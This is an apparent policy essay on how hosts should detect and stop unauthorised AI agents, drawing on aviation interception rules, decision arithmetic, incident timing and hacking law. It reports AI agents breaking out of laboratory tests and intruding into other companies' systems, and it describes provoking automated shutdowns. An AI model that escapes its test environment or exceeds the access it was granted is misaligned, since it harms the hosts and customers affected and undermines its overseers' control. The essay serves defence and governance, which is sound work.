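The escort to an airport is a useful model for stopping an agent. Before ordering an airliner to land, ICAO wants the interceptors to make sure that it has enough fuel and that the runway is long enough (2,500 metres for a transport aircraft). It also wants them to give the pilot time to prepare, because only the pilot can judge whether the landing is safe. Similarly, a host knows its own systems but not what the agent has left half finished. If the railway must stop the passenger's assistant, it could first let the assistant finish buying the new ticket. But a host should immediately stop an intruder that is running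 its own commands.

### Numbers, speed and copies

A fighter jet can end the problem by escorting a single airliner out of the country, but when agents share methods and credentials, as they did at Hugging Face, a host has to deal with them as a group.

An aircraft also shows up on radar whether or not it identifies itself, although some military aircraft are hard to detect. An agent with a valid password doesn't stand out like this. The aviation rules deal with what happens after detection, and most of the known hosts in 2026 never detected the agent.

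Speed is a less clear-cut difference between aircraft and agents. The crew of the Vincennes had about seven minutes, roughly as long as the attacker at the American high school needed. But the crew could see how far away the airliner was and estimate when it would reach them. A host can't tell from an agent's last action whether the agent will find a password in a second or an hour.

On the other hand, a host can stop an agent where it is, while an airliner has to keep flying and can circle only as long as its fuel lasts. A host can hold an upload or a suspicious request for ten minutes with little disruption, and use the delay to look for the kind of evidence that the crew of the Vincennes had no time to find.

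### Private hosts and agents without crews

Interceptors act for states, which agreed to these rules because they had a common interest in them. Almost every state has airliners that stray into foreign airspace, and also has to deal with foreign aircraft that stray into its own. Most hosts are private companies, and many never send agents into other hosts' environments, so they have less to offer in return for cooperation.

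The largest technology companies are an exception. Google runs a cloud that other people's agents can enter, and its own model has entered other companies' systems. OpenAI was both deployer and host in July. Companies like these have reason to want the same rules for deployers and hosts, and could be the first to agree on them.

The most important difference is that an aircraft has people on board. The states that adopted Article 3 bis appealed to "elementary considerations of humanity" and the lives of passengers and crew. Ending an agent's session kills nobody, and the deployer can usually restart the agent. A host therefore has no reason to treat disconnection as a last resort, the way air forces treat weapons.

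The main reason for restraint is to protect the people around the agent, such as Marlow's customers or the households that a water utility supplies. Measures that could hurt these people or destroy their data should come last, whatever happens to the agent. Misidentification is dangerous for the same reason, since the host may act against an innocent customer.

### Drones

Drones are a closer comparison than crewed aircraft because, like AI agents, they carry nobody. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American military drone over the Black Sea, then struck it, and the drone was lost. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), these actions would have breached the Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and Russia if the drone had had a crew. Rules designed to protect crews may therefore give an uncrewed machine little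 protection, even where a clash over it could start a wider conflict.

War on the Rocks recommends that the United States and China extend their existing agreements to uncrewed systems. It also recommends standard signals for these systems and a way for a machine to indicate that its operator has lost control. But it warns that scenario exercises suggest such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis.

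A loss-of-control signal would suit agents that stray from tests. The deployer may not know that anything is wrong, so the scaffolding would have to send the signal itself. For example, if a laboratory believes that its test has no internet connection, the scaffolding could check before the agent starts by trying to reach a public website that the laboratory owns. If it succeeds, it cancels the run and alerts the staff. This check might have prevented the intrusions that followed from mistaken internet connections, but not the July attack, in which the agents broke out after the test had begun.

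In the United States, the Remote ID rule requires most registered civilian drones to broadcast an identification code, their position, and the position of the control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the code, but only the authorities can use it to look up the owner. This resembles the licence plates that Chan and colleagues propose for agents. The pilot's position is at least as useful as the owner's name, because a police officer can walk over and ask the pilot to land the drone. For an agent, the equivalent is a telephone number that somebody at the deployer answers.

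US law also limits who may disable a drone. Drones are legally aircraft, so anyone who destroys or takes control of one may be committing a federal crime. Congress has exempted the defence and energy departments, and in 2018 it gave similar powers to the departments of Homeland Security and Justice. In December 2025 it extended these powers to state and local police and prison agencies whose staff have completed approved training. That law did not include private property owners, so stadium staff who see a suspicious drone have to call an authorised agency.

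There are good reasons to keep the list short, since a jammer can disrupt other people's radio equipment and a disabled drone may fall on somebody. But the restriction would be a poor rule for a host's own systems, because ending a session there endangers far fewer people and most intrusions would be over before an official arrived. The restriction is a better model for action against machines that belong to others.

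### What to adopt and who would have to agree

A host can adopt much of the model without a deployer's cooperation. It can publish its boundaries, hold new uploads in a separate area, label unknown agents as unknown, and prepare a safe place to confine an agent. It can also call the account owner before doing anything that would hurt other users, though this requires someone to answer.

Signals do need agreement, because 121.5 MHz is useful only if pilots and interceptors both listen to it. Deployers and hosts would have to settle on one form of stop notice and one place to put it. Aviation suggests that they should also agree on replies. An intercepted pilot can explain what is wrong in a word or two, and several of the set phrases would suit an agent:

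| Phrase | Meaning from a pilot | Possible meaning from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CALL SIGN | The aircraft's identity | The deployer's name and telephone number |
| WILCO | Understood, will comply | The agent is stopping, and its scaffolding has alerted the deployer |
| CAN NOT | Unable to comply | Stopping now would leave a task half finished |
| AM LOST | Position unknown | This does not seem to be the system named in the agent's instructions |
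| HIJACK | Hijackers have taken control | Somebody other than the deployer may be directing the agent |

The reply "AM LOST" might have helped in May. If Gemini had left a standard message with contact details each time it stopped, the three companies could have learned of the intrusions the same day. A criminal's agent could send the same message to gain time, so a host should treat it only as a reason to telephone the deployer, not to loosen any restriction.

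A standard of this kind would not have to wait for a treaty. Article 3 bis needed 102 ratifications to enter into force and reached that number only in 1998, fourteen years after states adopted it. The technical rules took effect much faster. ICAO adopted the interception signals in February 1975 and revised the interception rules in March 1986, and each change took effect within nine months. ICAO's *Doc 9433*, which followed from a decision made less than four months after the loss of flight 007, brings together interception rules from seven annexes and two sets of procedures. A similar manual would help hosts, whose guidance is scattered across many agencies' publications.

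ICAO could act quickly because its members had already agreed in 1944 to work towards common standards. No similar agreement exists for AI agents. The nearest substitute is a technical body such as the IETF, whose group on signed web requests has been slow to meet its own deadlines. Large laboratories and cloud companies could start sooner by agreeing on a format among themselves and requiring it in their contracts.

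Flight 007 shows that an agreed signal doesn't help if nobody uses it. Software has an advantage here, because a check built into the scaffolding runs every time, without a commander having to decide to use it. Hosts can also rehearse by sending their own agent into a test area every week to see whether it obeys, whereas ICAO forbids practice interceptions of civil aircraft because every interception is dangerous.

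The inquiry may be the hardest part to copy. Under the Chicago Convention, the state where an accident happens investigates it, while the aircraft's home state may send observers and receives the report. For agents, the host would lead the inquiry, and the deployer would supply transcripts and someone who can explain them.

This works only if both sides hand over their records. ICAO began investigating flight 007 in 1983 but could not finish without the flight recorders, which the Soviet authorities had kept. In December 1992 ICAO asked everyone involved for the original tapes, and it completed its report the next year. An inquiry run by one side alone will also struggle to convince the other. After flight 655, the United States investigated its own ship. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes the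 defence secretary's approval of the findings and his instruction to withdraw an administrative censure.

Hosts and deployers would therefore need to agree in advance how long to keep their records, how to remove other victims' secrets from them, and who may examine the rest. A voluntary promise may be enough between companies that want to keep each other's trust. A small host with no contract with the laboratory will probably need a public authority that can demand the transcripts.

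## How sure a host must be before it acts

The crew of the Vincennes fired because they had misidentified an aircraft. A host can also misjudge an unknown agent, or it can wait so long that a real intruder spreads through its systems. People who want to contain every unauthorised agent immediately worry mainly about acting too late, while those who would warn first worry mainly about false alarms. How sure a host should be depends on how often its alarms are right, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how fast the agent can act.

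### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose, using invented figures, that a host has a million sessions a day and 100 of them belong to hostile agents. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it raises 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

When hostile agents are rare, most of the visitors flagged by even a very accurate detector are harmless. This base-rate problem is easy to miss because a detector that catches 99% of intruders sounds like one whose alarms are right 99% of the time.

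The same detector's alarms would be much more reliable on an internal network with 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them hostile. It would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct. This explains part of the disagreement, because supporters of immediate containment mostly have in mind an agent that is already running commands on internal machines, while supporters of a gradual response are thinking of visitors to a public site.

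Decoys can help a host be more certain before it acts. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Cyber Decoy Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* reports CISA's view that decoys tend to produce alerts defenders can trust.

Some intrusions are much harder to detect than in the example. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes attackers who ran commands through AI applications already on the victims' computers, including Claude Code and ChatGPT. Mike Nichols of Elastic warns that this looks exactly like activity by the employee who installed the tool. Flagging every unusual action by an AI application would catch more of these attackers, but DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software* points out that it could also produce too many alerts.

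### A rule for deciding

Let p be the probability that the agent is hostile. A measure is worth taking when:

p × loss averted > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong restriction

Restricting the agent is justified when the loss the host can expect to prevent is greater than the harm it can expect to do by restricting a harmless agent. This means that p, the probability that the agent is harmful, must exceed the harm from a wrong restriction divided by the sum of that harm and the loss a correct restriction would prevent.

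Let p be the probability that the agent is hostile. Suppose that slowing a hostile agent averts a loss of 50, and slowing a harmless one causes a loss of 1. (These figures are invented, and the unit could be pounds or hours of lost work.) Slowing is worthwhile when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suspending the agent's account averts a loss of 200 if the agent is hostile but causes a loss of 50 if it is harmless, so suspension is worthwhile when p is above 50/250, or 20%. At 21%, slowing is still the better choice because its expected benefit is larger. Suspension becomes better when p is above about 25%, the point where 200p − 50(1 − p) equals 50p − (1 − p).

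| Probability that the agent is hostile | Expected gain from slowing | Expected gain from suspending | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.5 | −47.5 | Neither |
| 9% | 3.6 | −27.5 | Slow |
| 22% | 10.2 | 5.0 | Slow |
| 83% | 41.3 | 157.5 | Suspend |

When a host is 9% sure that a flagged account is an unauthorised agent, it should slow the account and gather evidence. Suspending every flagged account for a day would prevent losses of 19,800 but do about 50,000 worth of harm to harmless users. Slowing them all would prevent losses of 4,950 and do about 1,000 worth of harm.

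New evidence can quickly change what the host should do. Suppose that half of the flagged hostile agents and 1% of the flagged harmless visitors try a planted password while the host is slowing them down. That gives about 50 hostile sessions and 10 harmless ones, so an agent that tries the password is about 83% likely to be hostile, and the host should suspend it. About 5% of the sessions that don't try it are hostile, so the host should keep slowing those. The host can also check what the account normally does. Palmer (2026), in *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*, quotes Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam, who thinks such context is the one advantage defenders have over attackers.

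The stakes matter as much as the evidence. If the agent holds an administrator's credential and suspending it would avert a loss of 5,000, suspension is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is correct exceeds about 1%. The host should therefore suspend the agent when that probability is 9%, even though the alarm is probably false.

The host doesn't need exact figures. In the original example, slowing would remain the right choice if the true probability were 4.5% or 18% instead of 9%. Hosts are most likely to underestimate the harm from a wrong restriction, because some of the customers they turn away will leave without complaining.

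### Delay, linked alarms and attackers who adapt

The rule treats the loss averted as fixed, but that loss usually shrinks while the host waits. If suspending the agent would avert a loss of 200 now but only 100 in ten minutes, how sure the host must be before suspending it rises from 20% to 33% in that time. Gathering evidence first makes sense only if slowing the agent holds it back or the evidence arrives quickly.

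The rule also treats each alarm separately, although many can have the same cause. If the maker of a popular assistant changed how fast the assistant opened pages, the detector might flag thousands of its users in one morning. Suspending them all would do more harm per account than suspending one, because the host's staff could not restore so many accounts quickly. A second detector that also reacted to speed would flag the same users and add almost no evidence.

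But links between alarms can also reveal an attack. When agents share their methods, as hundreds did at Hugging Face, ten weak alarms with the same pattern deserve more attention than any one of them alone.

Attackers also adapt. If they changed their behaviour so that the detector caught only half of them, about 50 of 1,050 alarms would be correct, or roughly 5%. The host would also miss 50 hostile agents a day instead of one. It should therefore keep testing its detector against new methods, since the 99% figure applies only to the attackers in the original test.

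### How fast intruders move

Elastic, which sells security software, found an average of eight minutes between infection and the use of stolen credentials in 27 confirmed cases on its customers' computers. The cases involved password-stealing malware in general, not specifically AI agents. DQ Channels dates the research to between April and September 2026.

Some intrusions were faster. In one case from the security company CrowdStrike, described in Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026), attackers stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. In another, attackers gained administrator rights over a cloud account and then sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models within two minutes, at the victim's expense.

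CrowdStrike also measures breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and its first move to another system. The average fell from 84 minutes in 2022 to 29 minutes in 2025. (Palmer describes breakout time as the time until the attacker leaves, which is not how CrowdStrike uses the term.)

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) covers cases in which one group broke in and passed its access to another. The median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The 22-second figure needs some care, because such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, and the second group may not start work immediately. In one case, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the first hands-on activity.

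Figures for AI agents are scarcer. The FBI says ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours in the fastest cases, which is not an average, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal used a framework of several agents to compromise thousands of credentials in that time. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites CrowdStrike's finding that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, or roughly 13 a day.

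These figures can't be combined into a single deadline, because they measure different intervals and several describe exceptional cases. They also don't show how much of the speed is due to AI. Mandiant concluded that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI, though the agent frameworks that worried governments in late 2026 came later. Still, a host that discovers a stolen credential should assume it has only minutes to respond.

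The period before an intruder gets in can be much longer. According to SANS, four days passed between the first reconnaissance and the full attack in July. A host that notices the reconnaissance has time to ask the agent to identify itself.

### How long people take

Roth's hour for deciding whether to take a system offline is longer than many of these intrusions last. But most hosts lose far more time before they learn of an intrusion. According to Mandiant's data for 2025, organisations that detected an intrusion themselves took about nine days to do so, while those that heard of it from someone else took a median of 25 days.

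Whether a host acts at once or in stages matters only if its alarms get prompt attention. Better decision-making software would have done little for a host like Hugging Face that weekend, when no alarm reached anyone who could act. SANS suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

False alarms also take up the time of staff on shift. If each of the 1,099 alarms in the invented example took five minutes to check, the host would need about 92 hours of work a day, or more than eleven people on eight-hour shifts. Many teams have little time to spare. MeriTalk cites Elastic's finding that two-thirds of security operations centres lose a full day each week bringing together data from separate tools. Software therefore has to deal with most alarms before a person sees them.

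### What software can do without approval

Security chiefs disagree about how much more of their defence to automate. In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud argues that requiring a person in many defensive processes makes them too slow against an attacking agent. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, says his company has already removed people from some high-confidence cases. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx replies that many organisations' security isn't mature enough to let AI control it.

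Both sides could probably agree on many individual measures. Software can safely act alone when the host can undo the measure before it seriously hurts a harmless user:

| Measure | What it takes to undo | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Slow a session or hold an upload | Lift the cap or publish the file | Software |
| End one session or suspend one ordinary account | Let the user log in again or restore the account | Software, with a prompt review by a person |
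| Revoke a credential that a live service uses | Issue a new one and install it everywhere the service needs it | The person on call |
| Isolate a group of machines | Check and reconnect them, after customers' work has stopped | A named manager |
| Delete a machine or its data | Restore a copy, if there is one | A named manager, once staff have saved the evidence |

Whether a measure is reversible also depends on the user. The railway can restore a suspended account in ten minutes, but a passenger whose train leaves in five will still miss it. A cautious host would have software slow such an account rather than suspend it, unless the evidence against the account was strong.

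Help Net Security reports that the Cloud Security Alliance counts approval chains that still require human sign-off among the hardest gaps for defenders to close. This is another reason to give managers their authority before an incident. Saul, who runs the team at Amazon's cloud business that helps customers respond to incidents, has seen containment do more damage than the attacker because nobody had worked out which services depended on the affected system. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2025), he advises organisations to prepare a decision tree for each AI component, listing the possible measures, the harm each would do to the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm.

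The water utility could do the same for its whole network. The engineer on call might have authority to disconnect the billing system, while only the operations manager or a named deputy could disconnect the pump controls. The plan should also cover what happens if nobody answers. After five minutes, for example, software could block a stolen credential on any new machine but let existing services keep using it, which would slow the intruder without cutting off the water.

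The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that incident response firms may be hard to get during a surge of attacks, so a host's response plan shouldn't depend on one of them approving each step.

Before giving software more authority, a host can let it recommend measures while people decide, then compare its recommendations with their decisions. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggests logging the AI's decisions and calculating how often a human reviewer would have made the same ones. The overall rate of agreement can mislead, because in the example with a million sessions, software that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. The host should count false restrictions and missed intruders separately, and check some cases again later, because the reviewer may be wrong too.

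### Provoked shutdowns

An intruder that knows what triggers an automatic measure can use that measure to cause an outage. Suppose the model hub processes uploads on 40 machines, and its software isolates any machine on which an uploaded file runs commands. An intruder uploads one such file and notices that uploads become slightly slower. It then sends many more from different accounts, until every machine has received at least one. The software correctly detects the files and takes all 40 machines offline. The hub can no longer accept uploads, even though the intruder never gained administrator rights.

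No AI agent is known to have turned a host's security controls against it during an intrusion, but the idea is old. If a website locks an account after several wrong passwords, anybody who knows the username can lock out its owner. In some ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, attackers forced password changes on privileged accounts, which locked the victims out of their emergency access.

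The decision rule needs a correction here, because it counts the cost of a restriction only when the agent is harmless. Isolating a machine hurts the other customers on it even when the alarm is right. The host should add this harm to the right-hand side:

p × loss averted > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong restriction + harm to other users

Suppose isolating a machine prevents 200 units of harm if the agent is harmful, causes 50 if it is harmless, and causes another 100 to other users in either case. Isolation is then worthwhile only if the probability that the agent is harmful is above 60%. Even if software counts the harm to other users, it could still shut down the hub by considering one machine at a time, because losing the first machine barely affects customers but losing the last one stops the service.

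The host therefore needs to limit how many machines its software can isolate on its own. The software might isolate up to four of the 40 machines and then call a person before isolating any more. An intruder who really controlled ten machines would keep six of them until somebody answered, but the host can reduce that risk by letting the software take milder measures on the rest, such as holding all new uploads from recently opened accounts. The host should also aim each measure at whoever caused the alarm. If somebody at an unfamiliar address keeps guessing Marlow's password, the host should block the address and leave Marlow's account open.

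### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The thresholds above are based on invented figures because hosts rarely publish real ones. The most useful figure would be the rate of false restriction. For each measure, a host would report how many accounts it restricted, how many of these proved harmless, and how long it took to restore them. It would need to investigate a random sample of cases, since counting complaints would miss customers who left without complaining.

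A host needs a large sample to show that false alarms are rare. If it checks 300 restricted accounts and finds that none was harmless, it can be fairly confident only that fewer than about 1% of restricted accounts are harmless. To show that a detector flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless sessions, the host would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

Simulated attacks can show how quickly a host responds. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two organisations that asked CISA's testers to attack them. At one, the testers took over several workstations and gained wider access rights, and the security team never flagged them. At the other, the security team caught and isolated the first attempt, so the testers had to continue as if they had already broken in. Two volunteers can't show how a typical host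 performs, but the contrast suggests that hosts differ too much for a single rule about waiting before they act.

Future exercises could use agents as attackers and record when the first alarm sounded, when a person saw it, when someone decided how to respond and when the response took effect. Some exercises should take place at night and on weekends. SANS also suggests practising with two or more serious incidents in the same week.

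The case for acting at once would be much stronger if agents in these exercises regularly stole data before anyone could respond, and if real hosts reported few false restrictions. If false restrictions were common and slowing an agent usually held it back until a person arrived, hosts should respond in stages.

A large host could test this on sessions near the threshold, where it doesn't know which measure is better. It could choose at random whether to slow or suspend each one, then compare the losses and the harm to customers. It should leave out any session in which an agent has run its own commands or used a stolen credential, because the possible damage is too great for an experiment. Few hosts will want to publish how often they shut out their own customers, but an agency such as CISA could collect the results and publish only the totals.

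## What the law allows a host to do

Even when a host is certain that an agent is hostile, the law gives it wide freedom to act on its own systems but very little on anyone else's. Privacy rules also limit how a host may identify an agent. A clear warning can help make a visit an offence where the law would otherwise tolerate it.

### Monitoring one's own systems

The US federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept electronic communications, including data passing between computers. But a party to a communication may record it, so a host can normally log the requests that visitors send to its own website. A host may also monitor people who consent, which is why many company networks show a monitoring notice at login.

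A cloud company that only carries a tenant's traffic isn't a party to it, so to intercept that traffic it needs the Act's exception for service providers. The exception lets the company's staff intercept communications when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the company's rights or property. That would cover tracking an intruder who moves from machine to machine with a stolen administrator password, but would be unlikely to cover reading every tenant's traffic for months in case an agent appears.

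The Act also has an exception for computer trespassers, meaning people who use a computer without authorisation, but it mainly helps investigators. If the owner agrees, an official conducting a lawful investigation may intercept a trespasser's communications, as long as the official doesn't collect anyone else's. The exception doesn't cover anyone the owner knows to have a contract to use the computer. In the model hub example, the FBI could not use the exception to monitor Marlow's own misconfigured agent, but could probably use it to monitor a thief using Marlow's token. The host can't tell the two apart at first, so the provider exception is a safer basis for its own monitoring.

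The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies a clearer right to monitor their own systems for security purposes. It lapsed in autumn 2025 and Congress then revived it only for short periods, so a host should check that it is in force before relying on it.

In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 bans interception without lawful authority. Regulations from 2018 let businesses monitor their own systems to detect unauthorised use, provided they make reasonable efforts to tell users.

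European and British data protection law adds another limit, because logs usually contain personal data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that even a changing network address can be personal data if the website has a legal way to find out who used that address. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises network security as a legitimate reason for processing such data, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

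The GDPR sets no fixed limit on how long a host may keep logs. France's data protection authority generally recommends six months to a year. Parnes's figures on late warnings suggest that a host should keep them for a year, which is at the upper end of that range. A host also needs a good reason to send personal data to outsiders. A notice to several laboratories that lists only times, network addresses and system names is easier to justify than one with customers' names.

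A host can ask a cloud company to name its customer, but can't compel an answer by itself. In the United States, the host can sue the unknown customer as "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena. English courts can order a company that has innocently become mixed up in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. Both routes are far too slow for an intrusion in progress.

Since August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has helped police get data faster by letting authorities in one member state demand it directly from a provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens life or safety.

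### When access becomes unauthorised

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can sue. The Act doesn't say what makes access unauthorised, so the courts have had to decide.

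In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had used his own valid password to look up a licence plate for money, though his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because liability depended on whether the "gates" to the computer, or to a particular area of it, were up or down for him, not on his reason for going in. The Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies do too.

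Under this test, an agent probably doesn't break the Act by using a valid account for a purpose the host dislikes. It almost certainly does if it exploits a flaw to open another customer's private project and somebody intended it to do so.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) probably doesn't apply to web pages that anyone can read without logging in, according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had copied public profiles after LinkedIn told it in writing to stop. Under the court's reading, such a warning probably doesn't make copying public pages a CFAA violation. LinkedIn succeeded under contract law instead. A lower court found in November 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended the next month with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

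When a site requires a login, an explicit warning can determine whether further access is lawful. The Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually called *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, concerned Power, a website that collected people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' agreement, Power also sent promotional messages through their Facebook accounts. Facebook wrote to Power on 1 December 2008, ordering it to stop, and blocked its network address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

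The Ninth Circuit held that Power broke the law only after it received the letter, because until then it could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was enough. The judges compared Facebook to a bank that holds a customer's jewellery. A friend with the customer's key still needs the bank's permission to enter the building, and the bank can withdraw that permission. Similarly, the railway doesn't have to admit the passenger's assistant just because the passenger lets it use a railway account.

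Three details of the ruling affect how a host should write its warnings:

- Breaking a website's terms isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA.
- Getting round an address block isn't enough either, because the visitor may not know about the block or may think it was meant for somebody else at the same address.
- The court did not decide what happens when software automatically withdraws permission from anyone who breaks the terms.

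The last point is a problem for a response ladder whose early warnings all come from software. An automatic notice may well persuade an honest agent to leave, but a letter from a named employee to the deployer is better evidence in court. The host should also record how long its staff spend on the problem, because Facebook's staff hours counted towards the $5,000 threshold.

*Power Ventures* is still good law. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider the remedies and upheld the result in 2019.

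In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to do something in order to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. A warning is meant to establish that knowledge, so it has to reach a person. In Munirathinam's tests, no agent passed an advisory on to its user, so a warning shown only to an agent may not prove that the user knew the access was unauthorised.

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right, at least where the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Its preamble excludes prosecutions based solely on a breach of terms of service. A website's operator can still enforce its terms under contract law. In 2015, the Court of Justice held that EU database law did not prevent Ryanair from restricting the use of its flight data by contract.

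### Amazon and a customer's shopping agent

*Power Ventures* seemed to give websites a strong case against customers' agents, and Amazon relied on it against the AI company Perplexity. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of its site, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that shops in the customer's account without identifying itself. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not admit the company's agents, and it repeated this afterwards.

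Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction (an order that applies until trial) on 9 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for a unanimous panel that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers at all. Comet runs on the customer's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The customer therefore accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

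Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the assistant, so the assistant's actions are Perplexity's. Smith replied that this argument could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. He limited the ruling to the evidence before the court and did not rule on other claims, such as negligence. He also left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains access.

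In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed that Power accessed Facebook, so the only dispute was about permission. After the Amazon ruling, it is important to work out who is accessing the site before deciding whom to warn. A letter to the company behind an assistant may have little effect under the CFAA if the customer is the one accessing the site. If the agent runs on the company's own computers and contacts the host directly, the company is more likely to count as the one accessing it.

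Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

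At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees themselves had done, might be viable (Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, from about 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case has not reached trial, so nobody has yet established whether Perplexity broke the law.

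A company might also be liable if it gets someone else to enter. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published before the August ruling by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Ryanair's suit against Booking Holdings over data copied from behind a login. The court refused to dismiss the suit, holding that a company may be liable if it directs or induces another to break the CFAA. A jury later found for Ryanair, but in January 2025 the judge set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not proved the required $5,000 loss.

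Amazon has turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's shopping agent, and showing customers a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that these conditions bind the customer, whereas Amazon's complaints are about Meta. Amazon could not use its robots.txt file to refuse Muse, because the file can refuse bots only by name and Meta has not published a name for Muse.

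### When nobody meant the agent to enter

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's computers and weren't acting for a customer, so the Amazon ruling offers OpenAI less protection. But a prosecutor would have difficulty proving intent. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Smith reads "whoever" as covering people and companies but not software. On that reading, an agent's own goals can't count as the required intent. OpenAI meant its agents to attack test machines, but that doesn't show it meant them to attack Hugging Face.

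Gaining unauthorised access through carelessness is not an offence under these laws. The CFAA has separate offences for people who damage a computer recklessly or without meaning to, but these require that somebody intentionally accessed it without authorisation. The British offence requires both an intention to gain access and knowledge that it is unauthorised, and the EU directive covers only intentional acts.

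If a host tells a laboratory at 10:00 that its agent is inside the host's systems, and the laboratory lets the run continue until evening, the laboratory can no longer easily call the later access an accident. No court seems to have decided such a case, but the possibility is a good reason to warn a suspected deployer directly and keep proof of delivery. If the host has warned the wrong laboratory, that laboratory can check its records and say so.

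The victim can also sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. It would have to show that the deployer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused it harm. The ten US practices may help a court judge what was reasonable. But courts in many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a host whose main loss was its staff's time might recover little.

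A host has the right to disconnect an unauthorised agent from its own machines, whether or not anyone committed a crime by causing the intrusion.

### Blocking, suspending and isolating

A private host may generally decide who uses its computers. It does not need a court's permission to cap requests, end sessions, hold uploads or revoke credentials it issued. The August ruling left Amazon free to regulate agents through its terms of service, and Amazon did not need an injunction to block Muse.

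Hosts have to be more careful with people they have promised to serve. According to IAPP, Amazon suspended some customers' accounts over Perplexity's agent, then reversed the decision. Amazon's terms bound the customer, not Perplexity, so suspension probably made more legal sense than suing Perplexity, but it is a poor way to treat a shopper who has done nothing dishonest.

A cloud company's contract usually has a clause that lets it suspend a tenant whose account endangers others. That clause may not cover the neighbouring tenants who lose service when the company isolates a shared machine. Without a separate clause on emergency isolation, the company may owe them refunds or damages. The contract should specify what the company may isolate, how it will tell tenants and how soon it will review the decision. A very broad clause may not be enforceable against consumers, since British and EU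 law bars unfair terms.

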